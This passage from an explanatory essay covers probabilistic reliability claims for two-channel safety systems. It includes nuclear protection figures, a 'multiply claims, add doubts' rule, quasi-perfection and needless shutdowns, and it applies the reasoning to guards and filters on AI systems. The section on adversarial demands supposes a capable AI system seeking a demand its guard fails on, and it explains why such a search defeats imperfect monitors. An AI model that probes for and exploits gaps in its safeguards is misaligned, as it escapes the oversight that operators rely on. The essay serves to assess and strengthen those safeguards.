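For illustration, they set C at 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000), pA at 10⁻³ and pB at 10⁻². The result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. These are not the assessed figures for Sizewell B. They thought an assessor might defend a much lower C, such as 10⁻⁷, for two channels that share very little. They chose 10⁻⁵ because C also has to cover any other link between the assessor's beliefs, and because British nuclear guidance at the time recommended against claiming a lower figure for common causes.

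Keeping their values for C and pA, we can see what a better guard achieves:

| Chance that the guard is imperfect | System fails on at most one demand in |
|---:|---:|
| 100% (no credit for the guard) | 990 |
| 10% | 9,100 |
| 1% | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 91,000 |
| 0.01% | 99,000 |
| 0% | 100,000 |

A guard with a 10% chance of being imperfect cuts failures about ninefold. Reducing that chance from 1% to 0.1% cuts failures by almost half, but a flawless guard would then remove only 9% of the remaining failures. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby uses the 0.1% figure in an example and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all from common causes. Beyond this point, engineers would do better to work on whatever the two channels share than to make the guard simpler. Littlewood and Rushby class the A340's silenced fuel alarm as essentially a common-cause failure.

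Some claims go far below this floor. Zhao and colleagues report that 10⁻⁹ was claimed for the combined control and safety systems of the UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor. Defending that figure with this formula would require showing that the chance of any common cause was below one in a billion. Some engineers justify multiplying two failure rates by saying that each rate is very cautious. Zhao and colleagues reject this argument because nobody knows whether the caution is enough to make up for the dependence.

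### Adding the doubts

An assessor who cannot give an exact value for pA or pB may still be fairly confident of an upper limit for each. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo showed that the assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁸. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule holds no matter how the two beliefs are related, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong cannot exceed 5% plus 10%.

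The system could be much more likely to fail in the remaining 15%. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². In the worst case, both claims are wrong together and the system then fails on every demand. The average chance of failure could therefore be as high as 5%, and the 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² figures hardly affect that bound. If the assessor is also certain that pA is at most 10⁻³ and pB at most 10⁻¹, the bound falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so certainty about a modest limit can help more than high confidence in a strict one.

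Testing is a poor way to remove the doubt about perfection. A guard that passes 100,000 tests may be perfect, or may fail once in ten million demands, and the results look the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore introduce quasi-perfection, which means failing on no more than a tiny fraction ε of demands. If pB is now the chance that the guard is not even quasi-perfect, then:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

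Tests can support this weaker claim. In one of their examples, ε is one in a million and the guard starts with at least a 22% chance of being perfect, the share of Knight and Leveson's programs that never failed. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the guard is not quasi-perfect could still be as high as 74%. After ten million, it is at most 0.014%. If the guard had to be truly perfect, the upper limit on the chance that it is not would stay at 76% even after ten million tests.

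For a reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴, which gives a 99% chance of no failure in the reactor's lifetime. But with pA at 10⁻³ and pB at 10⁻², this ε raises the bound from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. An assessor who wants to claim one failure in 100,000 demands needs a far smaller ε, and far more tests.

### Shutting down for no reason

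When either channel can stop a reactor, a second channel also adds needless shutdowns. Littlewood and Rushby account for these by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes. Unlike a missed shutdown, which can happen only when there is a demand, a needless one can happen at any time.

With the figures above and two demands a year, the guard reduces a reactor's missed shutdowns from about 0.002 a year to 0.00004. If it also causes one needless shutdown every ten years, it is worth having only if a missed shutdown does at least 50 times as much harm as a needless one. That is obviously true for a reactor, but less clear for a guard that interrupts a surgical robot.

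Simplicity helps here too, because a guard with no faults of this kind never acts needlessly. Where a false alarm would be dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest the chance of such a fault may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. They would accept about 10⁻³ if extensive testing showed that even a faulty guard seldom acts needlessly.

### When an opponent chooses the demands

All these figures assume that demands arrive at random. To estimate pA, engineers test channel A with demands in the same proportions as in real use. An opponent can change those proportions entirely. Even a slight change can make the estimate worthless, as *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* warns, because software can behave completely differently on two similar inputs.

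Littlewood and Rushby do not calculate what happens then, but their derivation needs only one change. Suppose an attacker, or a capable AI system that wants to get past its guard, finds a demand on which A fails and uses it. However good A's record is, pA is now close to 1:

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻²

The system's probability of failure may now be one in 100, about 500 times as high as one in 50,000, although neither channel has changed.

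The bound still holds because a perfect guard does not fail on any demand, whoever chose it. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, states the same principle for a single program, whose chance of failing cannot exceed its chance of being imperfect. This is the best argument for a guard simple enough to be perfect. A guard that is only quasi-perfect, or that fails on one random demand in a million, gives no such assurance, since an opponent who finds a demand that causes a failure can use it every time.

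Further work on the guard also becomes worthwhile when an opponent chooses the demands. Reducing pB from 1% to 0.1% then cuts the chance of failure almost tenfold, whereas with random demands it did not quite halve it.

The estimate of one in 100 may still be too low, because C was also meant for random demands. A misunderstanding that affects one demand in ten million hardly matters for a reactor, but an opponent can look for that demand. Against an opponent, C should be the chance that any shared weakness exists. If that is 1%, the total rises to about 2%.

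Long use has a similar effect even without an opponent. Imperfection is a lasting property of the guard, so if the guard has a fault, each failure by A is another chance for the fault to matter. With the same figures as before, the limits are:

| Random demands so far | Chance that A has failed at least once | Limit on the chance that the system has failed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.002% |
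| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1% |

A reactor may have 100 demands in its lifetime, while a guard on a busy AI service could receive 10,000 in a day. With that many demands, the limit is about as high as it would be with an opponent, and it depends almost entirely on pB.

### Where an estimate of imperfection comes from

Small size alone cannot make pB low enough. At one fault per thousand lines, a guard could be only ten lines long to have a 1% chance of containing a fault. Some faults are harmless, so this overestimates the chance of a dangerous one, but most of the confidence in the guard still has to come from verification.

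Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a guard with a formal proof. Rushby's 2009 paper shows how an assessor might divide the lower figure. He allows about 10⁻⁴ for mistakes in the formal statements, another 10⁻⁴ for gaps in what the proof covers, and 10⁻⁵ for errors in the proof software, for a total of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. He leaves out mistakes about what the system must prevent because he counts those against the whole system.

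He ranks the three dangers from personal experience and puts mistakes in the formal statements first. But in the verified software described earlier, most faults were in code that the proofs did not cover. His figure for proof software is harder to defend when an AI system writes the proof, since the false proof of July 2026 passed two checkers.

The ranking gives little information about the size of the numbers. All three verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had bugs, and Littlewood and Rushby's definition of perfection covers the whole channel, including its sensors and connections. If every bug counted, the share of imperfect systems in that small sample would be 100%. Those systems were research projects and much more complicated than a good guard, so 100% is certainly too high for a guard of 300 lines. But they do show that a large share of systems with proofs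 can be imperfect.

In principle, a team could estimate pB from a record of past projects. To support a pB of 1% with 95% confidence, it would need about 300 comparable guards, all built in the same way and none with a dangerous fault. For 0.01%, it would need about 30,000. Until someone has such a record, figures in this range, however precise they look, are expert judgements.

A reviewer of the 2017 paper asked whether assessors who might face legal consequences would be any more willing to guess a few limits than a full set of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the task remains difficult, but answered that an assessor who cannot support even these limits should refuse to give any, which would be the "safe and honest option".

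Assessors should also take care when combining the model with test results. *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) shows that the model's cautious assumption can then lead to overconfidence. The model assumes that an imperfect B always fails when A does. If A fails in a test and B works, the model therefore implies that B is perfect and the system can never fail, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from one failure of A. The assumption is sound for a single cautious estimate, but an assessor should drop it before using one channel's failures to update that estimate.

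The makers of AI guards have described them in terms other than pB. Wang and colleagues considered it feasible to verify their rule module as "bug-free", which amounts to setting pB to zero. The table above shows how much an opponent could gain if pB were actually 1%. Anthropic has published the number of serious failures that attackers found in its output filters. The count is useful evidence of reliability under attack, but it also shows that the filters are certainly imperfect, so their pB is 1 and they get no credit under the formula.

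The filters stop many attacks. But a team cannot multiply their failure rate by another guard's, because the attacks that get past the filters may also defeat the other guard. Instead, the team has to have people attack all the guards together and count how often they succeed. The team can use the product rule only for guards that might be perfect, such as a short checker that has been proved correct or an unplugged network cable.
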